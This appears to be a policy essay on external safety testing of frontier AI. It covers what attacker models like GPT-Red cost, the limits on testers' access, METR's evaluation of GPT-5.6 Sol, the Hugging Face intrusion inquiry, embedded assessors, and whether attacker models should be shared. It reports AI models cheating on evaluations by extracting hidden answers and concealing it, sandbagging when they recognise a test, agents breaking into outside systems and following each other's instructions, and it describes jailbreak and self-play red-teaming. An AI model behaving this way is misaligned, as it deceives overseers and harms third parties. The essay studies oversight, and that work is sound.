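An attacker like GPT-Red needs far more chips, but anyone with enough money can rent them. A large foundation or a government could pay $14 million for them, and some could pay several times that. If the run actually used closer to 10^26 operations, chips would be a much more serious barrier, because almost no non-profit could pay $139 million for one attacker.

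Staff could cost as much as the middle estimate for chips. The paper by Wallace and colleagues has 18 authors, and the project took more than a year. If we assume for illustration that each author cost $1 million a year, one year of their full-time work would cost $18 million. Epoch AI puts pay for the most sought-after researchers at leading developers above $30 million a year, which no university can match. But researchers outside those developers have designed effective attackers and trained them through self-play. Staff are probably a smaller obstacle than the pay gap suggests, because enough of the methods are public and outside researchers are skilled enough to use them.

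Training environments are harder to buy. OpenAI reused tasks from training its products, so it could spread their cost over two purposes. An outsider can use public collections such as AgentDyn and have language models write more environments. Nobody has published a price for environments as varied as GPT-Red's. Much of that variety came from OpenAI's knowledge of how its products work, which a contractor would have to work out from the outside.

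Access to the models is the most concentrated resource, because only their developer can grant it. An outside group can pay to query a released model, but it needs the developer's permission to retrain that model during self-play or to test an unreleased version. Even invited testers often share a single connection with strict usage limits, according to Axios. An outside group could instead train a large attacker against open models and then try it on closed ones. The university attacker's results suggest that this would partly work, since its attacks carried over much better to GPT-6 Luna than to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a funder with 7 million chip-hours would need OpenAI's agreement to train an attacker directly against a target like Sol at GPT-Red's scale, with the target learning in response.

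## What else do outside testers need, and who sets the terms?

The developer of a closed model decides which version outside testers see, how fast and for how long they can query it, and often what they can publish. A larger budget seldom makes up for restrictions on any of these.

### What each restriction hides

Developers limit how many requests a user can send per minute, and invited testers often share one connection. Suppose a group wants to train the attacker from the earlier cost example, which needs 2.1 million runs of the target for its 100,000 scored attacks. If the target is an agent that needs 20 requests per run, the group has to send 42 million requests. In this invented example:

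1. At 1,000 requests a minute, the training takes 42,000 minutes, or 29 days.
2. If five organisations share the limit equally, it takes 146 days.
3. If the developer also grants only ten days, the group gets through about 6,900 scored attacks, or 7% of its plan.

Unlimited credits would not change these figures. The group would end up with a weaker attacker than it could have trained, and the target would look more secure than it is.

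More machines don't always make up for a short testing window, because some of the work has to happen in order. Yin and colleagues, for example, had to train their attacker on one GPT model after another. Testers who notice something odd on the last day also have no time to find out whether it is a real flaw or a mistake in their test.

Refusals by the target cause a different error when testers want to know what a model is able to do:

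observed score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

A model that refuses 90% of dangerous tasks and completes half of the rest scores 5%. A model that attempts every task and completes only 5% gets the same score, but the first is much more dangerous if someone gets past its safeguards. Testers need a version without the safeguards to tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has recognised a test.

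Uninvited testers work under the same terms of service as ordinary customers, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak test involves doing just that. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argue that such rules discourage good-faith research, because researchers fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or take legal action. A suspension can also distort a study. If the developer's monitoring cuts off the most aggressive attacks first, the remaining results make the model look safer than it is. But the rules don't stop all such research. Yin and colleagues ran their successful attacks through developers' ordinary paid interfaces and published the results.

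Invited testers usually need the developer's approval to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require testers to submit their research for written approval before publishing it. The outputs of unreleased models and any work based on them are confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on a test's result. But when no report appears, readers cannot tell whether nobody ran the test or the developer withheld approval. If two of ten testers found a serious flaw and only the other eight could publish, the published reports would show no serious flaw.

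### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had better access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than most outside testers get. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still could not produce a figure it considered robust.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

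| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The second interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. More credits would have allowed more runs, which might have narrowed the intervals but could not have shown which row was right. To determine that, METR would have needed tasks on which the model could not cheat, or a good argument for one way of counting, so the terms of access were not the main problem here.

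Access mattered more for METR's conclusions. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

METR also had to rely on OpenAI for information about the model's misbehaviour inside the company. Incidents disclosed by OpenAI and METR's own observations showed the model cheating and concealing what it had done. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, since more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. But a later model that seemed to misbehave less might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't check for this in an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

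METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. The two sides informally understood that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

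### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

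OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes.

The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back. After their second report pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI provided a fuller set for a third visit. They learned only then that a term they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the investigators would have had less complete data and probably made more errors of this kind.

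METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free API credits, and OpenAI allowed unusually high request rates. The credits came to roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so transcripts. Nobody could have read them all in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and an unreleased research model ran nearly all the rest.

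METR acknowledges that this caused problems. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so some of the summaries may be too charitable. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found no case of Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

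Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI supplied the credits for an inquiry into its own agents, and that the investigators used a model from the same family as those agents. The choice of model seems the more serious weakness, because it affected what the investigators saw. But it was hard to avoid, because analysing the raw transcripts with a rival's model would have exposed OpenAI's confidential material to a competitor. An open model on isolated machines would have prevented that, but someone would have had to provide the machines, and the model might have analysed the transcripts less well.

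The credits matter too, because METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future work. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. A fee from an independent funder would not have removed this pressure, because OpenAI would still have decided whether to invite METR again.

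OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR says any redactions important to the conclusions are noted in the public report.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier proposed a much deeper inquiry, in which investigators could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The August investigators had extensive transcripts and answers from staff, but much less scope to look for causes. For example, one researcher suggested that the agents might have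 followed one another's instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some cases, but checking this was out of scope.

### Embedded assessors

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, wants outside testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

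Anthropic promised an arrangement of this kind in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access" in September. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of safeguards.

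On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what the company agreed with each:

| Assessor | Subject | Known arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
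| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December |

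The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and office space. The team can request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

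Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Assessors can therefore appeal to someone outside the team they are assessing, but only within OpenAI's own governance.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one such model. The committee will get the full version.

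The restriction on internal models is significant. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model, and Transluce could not have published its test results on that model under these terms. METR could publish much of what it found in August because OpenAI agreed to different terms for that investigation.

Apollo's agreement is more specific about unfavourable findings. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly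 an essential part of the agreement. These explanations help readers judge how far to trust a report, but readers still can't check the evidence left out of it.

OpenAI's rules also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which in other fields limit how soon people can move between a company and the bodies that check it. Goodfire's case shows why such rules matter. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

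Critics object mostly to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four appeared to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews with employees important because they can point out what assessors have missed.

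OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Apollo's complaint is more serious, because it concerns whether testers can answer the question they were asked to study. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Testers who see only part of the training may find evidence that it rewarded subversion, but they cannot rule this out for the rest, even with more compute.

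### Why developers limit access

Security is the most common reason. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, examines the risks. The paper, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and contributions from 39 experts. The main risks include theft of the model, leaks of the knowledge needed to build a similar one, tampering, stolen passwords or keys, and access that stays open after a test ends.

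Giving outside testers deeper access is risky because model weights can leak, and a developer cannot recall them once people have copied them. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

Limits on testers do less to prevent someone from copying a model by training a new one on its answers, because anyone with a customer account could attempt this. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models this way through the ordinary paid interface. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that many of their examples did not involve outside testers.

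Outside testers can be attacked too. Two months after the theft of METR's API key, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. A small non-profit with unreleased models or confidential training records would still be an attractive target, and may find it hard to pay for the security that a large developer expects.

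Tests can also harm third parties by accident. OpenAI describes an outside test in which a model was supposed to attack a fictional website in a sealed environment. A configuration error left it connected to the internet, and the target's made-up name matched a real address, so the model broke into a real site. This is a good reason to require careful isolation, but not to trust only developers with such tests, since the Hugging Face attack came out of a test that OpenAI ran itself.

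Trade secrets are harder for outsiders to assess. Raw reasoning and training data could help a competitor, and METR accepts that developers may reasonably check reports for such material. But readers often need the same evidence to verify a finding, and the company the report is about decides what counts as secret.

Outsiders also lack the means to run some experiments. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few groups other than major developers had the infrastructure and skills to repeat this work, so OpenAI invited outsiders to review the methods and results. The reviewers commented over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the training in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. Such a review can catch a poor method at little cost, but it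 is much less likely to reveal a danger that OpenAI's own search missed, because the reviewers don't run their own search.

### Do testers have any right to access?

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for people who test released products without an invitation. A legal safe harbour would be a developer's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a developer might approve only friendly researchers, they suggest that the developer either let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies or offer a transparent appeal.

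The proposal would place little burden on developers and would help groups like the university team that attacked GPT-5.6. It would remove the threat of punishment but not entitle anyone to raw reasoning, unreleased models or compute. Developers would also have to distinguish real researchers from criminals who claim to be testing, which is one reason to have an independent body vet testers.

Hurel and colleagues address deeper access by listing the risks each kind of access creates and the precautions the developer, the tester or both can take. For example, a tester might get only the data needed for a particular question, with access that expires on a fixed date. They argue against blanket restrictions because even simple queries carry some risk and a developer can make deeper access safer. A shared list of precautions could spare testers from negotiating security from scratch with every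 company. But the paper does not define how much access is enough, and a developer could follow all of its advice and still refuse a tester's request.

The European Union comes closest to setting such a requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Hurel and colleagues quote its commitment to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". This access includes, where appropriate, a model's internal components and versions without safeguards. Compute is one of the resources, though the Code sets no minimum amount.

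The Code also requires signatories to give suitable external evaluators free access to a model after its release, for research on the most serious risks. It contains a form of safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet conditions such as leaving users' private data alone. A developer can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days after learning of it. OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 require its written approval for publication and contain no such deadline.

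These commitments have gaps. A signatory can release a model without an external evaluation if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Developers also choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code does not define "appropriate access", and that researchers disagree about what "sufficient" means. The same commitment could cover a tester who gets a shared connection for ten days and one who gets the model's weights for six months.

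## Which parts of safety testing are public goods, and should attacker models be shared?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise outside evaluators access and resources, but far more people rely on the results of testing than take part in it or pay for it. Economists have studied goods of this kind since the 1950s. Their theory helps explain why OpenAI paid for GPT-Red while comparisons between developers have small budgets, and it is relevant to whether OpenAI should let others use the model.

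### Rivalry and excludability

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described non-rivalrous goods, which one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. Later textbooks added a second property, excludability, which a good has if its owner can practicably stop people from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) combines the two properties into four types of good. An oil reserve is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable. Academic journals are a club good, because any number of people can read an article but the publisher can lock out non-subscribers. Ocean fish are a common good, because nobody can keep others from catching them and every catch leaves fewer. A stable climate is a public good, neither rivalrous nor excludable.

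Safety testing involves all four:

| Part of testing | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, testers' time, a shared connection to a model | Yes | Yes | Private |
| An unreleased attacker model | No, apart from the compute to run it | Yes | Club |
| A published collection of attacks | Yes, if developers train on it | No | Common |
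| Published findings and methods | No | No | Close to public |

A published collection of attacks is a common good because developers can use it up. Once they train on it, their models may resist those attacks without resisting new ones, and the next tester learns much less from it. Findings and methods last longer, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that the expertise needed to apply such knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

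Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that safety itself is non-excludable, because a safety measure protects people well beyond the company or country that developed it. This is convincing for a disaster that could reach everyone, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, but less so for prompt injection. The training that made GPT-5.6 more robust mainly protects people who use GPT-5.6 or whose data it handles. Another developer's customers benefit only if OpenAI shares what it learned.

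### Who would pay for a $20 million test?

By Samuelson's reasoning, a public good is worth supplying when the benefits to everyone, added together, exceed its cost:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

A single buyer compares the cost only with its own benefit. In an invented example, a test costs $20 million and is worth $1 million to each of 100 parties, such as companies that use AI models, insurers and government departments:

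1. A party that buys the test alone pays $20 million for a gain of $1 million, so nobody does.
2. Together the parties would gain $100 million, or $80 million after paying for the test. With equal shares, each pays $200,000 and comes out $800,000 ahead.
3. A party that refuses to pay while the others go ahead keeps the full $1 million, so each has a reason to refuse. If more than 80 refuse, the rest would have to pay over $1 million each, and the test doesn't happen.
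4. Now suppose that one of the 100 is the model's developer, which gains $25 million because a safer product sells better. It pays the $20 million by itself, keeps $5 million, and leaves the other 99 with nothing to pay.

The economist Mancur Olson called a group like the one in step 4 "privileged", because at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, but it fits AI developers at least as well.

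The developer will pay no more for a test than it gains from the test itself. Suppose each outsider gains $600,000 of its $1 million from the safer product and $400,000 from reading the results, for example when choosing between products. The table adds two more tests, also with invented numbers.

| Activity | Cost | Developer's gain | Gain to the other 99 | Does the developer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
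| Test the model and repair it | $20 million | $25 million | $59.4 million | Yes |
| Publish the full results | $1 million | −$3 million, from lost sales | $39.6 million | No |
| Run a second, deeper test | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| Test four rivals' models in the same way | $80 million | $5 million | $120 million | No |

All four activities are worth their cost to the group as a whole, but the developer has a reason to pay for only the first. GPT-Red is a good example of the first. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the spending improved a product the company sells.

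Developers publish more than the example predicts. OpenAI described GPT-Red's training method and released many results, perhaps because good results attract customers and researchers. But a company can choose which results to publish. OpenAI's figures show each GPT model resisting GPT-Red better than the one before, but customers can't use them to tell whether a competitor's model is safer.

Comparisons across developers exist. Several developers and the UK AI Security Institute backed Gray Swan's contest, which shows that some of the parties who benefit can pool their money. But the prizes totaled only $40,000, and nobody has announced a pooled effort on the scale of GPT-Red.

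### Objections to the public-good argument

Developers have their own strong reasons to test. A developer whose assistant leaks private email loses customers and risks lawsuits. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of advanced models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A subsidy for tests that these companies would have run anyway would be wasted.

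This is a good objection to subsidising the first row of the table, but it doesn't apply to the other three. A developer also has less reason to prevent harm to people who are neither its customers nor likely to sue. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management remains voluntary, and that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested. If convincing tests become more expensive but developers gain no more from them, developers will find fewer of them worth paying for.

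One could also accept the whole analysis and conclude that the developer should pay. An unsafe model resembles a polluting factory, whose owner keeps the profit while others bear some of the damage. Governments often make polluters pay for their pollution. Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of collective responsibility must not make leading developers less accountable. In the example, a law that made the developer liable for harm to the other 99 could make the second, deeper test a good investment. Liability would do less to encourage publication, since the risk of lawsuits gives a developer another reason to keep its failures quiet.

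The argument supports paying for tests whose benefits are widely spread, but not necessarily having governments do the testing themselves. A government can employ testers or hire a private company, and which works better depends on who has the skills, access and independence.

The most awkward problem is that criminals can read published findings too. If nobody can keep customers from using a finding, nobody can keep attackers from using it either, so the expected harm belongs in the sum:

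publish if total benefit to readers > cost of publishing + expected harm from misuse

In the example, publication costs $1 million and is worth $39.6 million to readers. Publishing would be a mistake if it let attackers do $50 million of damage. It would be worthwhile again if the developer first repaired the flaw, cutting the expected damage to $5 million. Deciding what to publish and when can therefore matter more than choosing between openness and secrecy.

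### The Venice statement

The best-known call to treat AI safety as a global public good came from a meeting in Venice, held from 6 to 8 September 2024, of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together scientists and policy experts from several countries. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

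IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls safety a global public good because the risks are global and countries have to manage them together. The signatories did not work out which parts of safety are rivalrous or excludable.

The first request was for emergency preparedness, in which national authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for disasters, and an international body would bring them together. The second was for developers to make a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above a set level of capability. The third was for independent research into safety and into ways for states to check developers' claims.

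IDAIS wanted independent auditors to examine models before release, with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. The assessors who began working with OpenAI in late 2026 have some of this access, but by voluntary agreement and within limits OpenAI sets.

IDAIS also wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to set up research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, but it gave no percentage. For a sense of scale, 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion, which would pay for about 70 training runs like GPT-Red's at the earlier middle estimate of $14 million each.

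The signatories did not expect testing to be enough. They wrote that it gives only a coarse-grained understanding of a model, which fits the evidence that one can learn little from failed attacks about whether untried attackers would succeed.

Other groups have applied the term to different things. Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice statement with the Manhattan Declaration, also from September 2024, and a Chinese working report from the same year. The declaration treats scientific understanding of AI as the public good, while the report treats the ability to govern AI as the public good. An advisory body to the United Nations also included institutions and development infrastructure. People can therefore agree that AI safety is a global public good and still disagree about who should hold a tool like GPT-Red, which the Venice statement doesn't discuss.

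### What OpenAI gains and outsiders lose

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house so that criminals cannot use it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company will not release it. According to OpenAI's announcement, by the end of its training GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI still lists GPT-5.5 among its supported models, so anyone with a copy of GPT-Red could attack products people use now.

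Because of this caution, only OpenAI can use GPT-Red or check its results. When OpenAI reports how rarely GPT-Red succeeds against a new model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, change the scenarios or give GPT-Red more attempts. Other developers also can't use it to find weaknesses in their own models.

Keeping a non-rivalrous tool exclusive also wastes money if others have to build it again. Suppose an attacker costs $14 million to train and each test costs $100,000 to run. If 100 organisations each train their own attacker and run one test, they spend $1.41 billion in total, compared with $24 million if they share one attacker.

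If all 100 organisations shared one attacker, they would miss the same flaws, and developers could train their models to beat it. GPT-5.6 had become highly resistant to GPT-Red, yet a university team's small attacker still broke GPT-5.6's two cheaper versions in many cases. Some duplication is therefore useful, but 100 separate attackers of GPT-Red's size would be far more than needed.

How much harm releasing GPT-Red would do depends on what criminals can already build. Small attacker models work against cheaper models, and GPT-Red's clearest advantage over a prompted GPT-5.5 was on hard cases. A release would therefore help both criminals and honest testers most on hard cases, since both can already handle many of the easy ones without GPT-Red.

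There are four main ways to share an attacker, or at least some of what it finds:

| Option | Who could use it? | Could outsiders check the owner's claims? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | Anyone with enough machines | Yes | Nobody can undo it |
| Share attacks after repair | Anyone | Partly, by replaying old attacks | Attacks may still work elsewhere |
| Give vetted organisations access | Those that the owner approves | Only if the terms allow it | The owner chooses its own checkers |
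| Run a hosted testing service | Anyone who submits a model | Only if someone neutral runs it | The operator learns others' weaknesses |

### Releasing the weights

Releasing GPT-Red in full would help outside testers the most. They could run it as often as their machines allowed, inspect it, and train it further against new targets. Criminals could do all of this too, and OpenAI would have no way to revoke their access.

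OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to share GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, so releasing the attacker would give away a frontier model that it sells. Waiting a few years would reduce both problems, but by then GPT-Red might be weak against the newest models.

A smaller attacker model would be a more realistic candidate for sharing than GPT-Red. The one OpenAI built on GPT-5.4-mini has already proved useful. Its weights are also closed, but OpenAI could apply the same training to one of its open models. That would give testers a better starting point than an open model without the training, and it would help criminals less than releasing GPT-Red would.

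### Sharing attacks after repair

In ordinary software security, researchers commonly tell the maker about a flaw, wait for a repair and then publish. Researchers at the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), published 50 days later on 13 September, describes how they did it and lists the affected software versions and the patches.

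A software patch can close a flaw completely, but further training usually only makes an attack on a model less likely to work. The Next Web reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model, and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. If OpenAI published 1,000 such attacks after training GPT-5.6, up to 230 might still work on it.

OpenAI could hold back the attacks that still work, but it would have to find them first. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95^10), so ten failures are weak evidence that it no longer works. The attack may also work on other companies' models, as those that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest often did. Trying 1,000 attacks 50 times each on 20 current models would take a million runs. At 70 cents per run, which is at the low end for tests of agents, that would cost $700,000.

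For this reason, testers may do better to publish the type of weakness and the success rates, and to give the attacks themselves only to the affected developers. Some reporting channels exist, such as OpenAI's bug bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announces a policy for reporting flaws that the company itself finds in other people's software.

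Researchers don't always use such channels. In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode published its automated test of Meta's open model Llama Scout, including some of the model's harmful outputs word for word, such as malicious code and instructions for making chemicals. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the researchers, confirmed to Help Net Security that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication". He said the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and demonstrate research. He argued that the techniques were already public and that the greater risk was that defenders would fail to test their systems before criminals did. He also acknowledged that tools like Dreadnode's reduce the skill needed to carry out attacks. Help Net Security quotes nobody from Meta.

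Dheekonda has a point about the techniques. Anyone could download Llama Scout and try them, and Meta could not have fixed the copies people already had. Advance notice would have achieved more with a closed model, which its developer can update for everyone at once. But Meta could still have warned users or worked on a later version, and Dheekonda had not checked whether later versions resist the same attacks.

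His defence is weaker for the outputs. Readers needed to know that the model had failed, how often and under what kind of attack, but they could have learned that without seeing usable malicious code. If the researchers had printed redacted excerpts and let Meta or an independent reviewer check the originals, the finding would have been almost as valuable to the public.

### Vetted access and Daybreak Red

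OpenAI already vets users before giving them access to another kind of dangerous ability. Its Daybreak programme gives approved users models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, so they can defend systems they are authorised to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the company introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August 2026.

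Daybreak Blue mainly reduces refusals in some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red extends this to stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. Organisations need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, describes that model as trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set.

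OpenAI does not list GPT-Red in either tier. The cyber models look for flaws in software, whereas GPT-Red writes text that misleads other AI models. The names are easy to confuse, especially because OpenAI also has a tool called Daybreak Red Team that supports security assessments in its coding software.

An approved organisation might still find Daybreak Red useful for testing AI models, because ordinary models sometimes refuse to help with legitimate tests. But it could not fine-tune the tier's main model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, into a specialist attacker. OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Red*, lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

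The terms would also make independent comparisons difficult. Daybreak Red is available only to approved businesses and other enterprises, not to individuals. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. A group that wanted to compare five developers' models would need OpenAI's approval to use the tools and each developer's permission to use them on its model. These rules are sensible for preventing break-ins, but they also let a developer block a test it doesn't want by refusing permission.

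OpenAI has been more open with outsiders who test its systems. On 2 November 2026, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Four days later it announced work with Hacktron, less than four months after Hacktron's researchers broke into its employees' accounts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), Hacktron will examine whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they connect to outside services. Both projects test the security of OpenAI's systems, so good results wouldn't show how well its models resist manipulation.

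A lack of money is unlikely to prevent a similar scheme for GPT-Red, since OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. If OpenAI gave vetted users access to GPT-Red, it could keep the weights on its own machines, record every use and suspend anyone who broke the rules. Users could still copy the attacks GPT-Red wrote, so the vetting would have to be strict.

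OpenAI would also choose who could check its claims. An independent body could vet the testers instead, as Longpre and colleagues suggested for protecting researchers' accounts. Approved testers would need the right to run GPT-Red against OpenAI's models and publish the success rates.

### A service that attacks submitted models

With a hosted service, a developer would submit a model or an agent, and the service would attack it and return a report, so testers would never handle the attacker model. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service that already does part of this, testing the AI applications and agents of enterprise customers. Customers may submit only what they own or have permission to test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the service uses GPT-Red. For people who want to run their own tests, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool.

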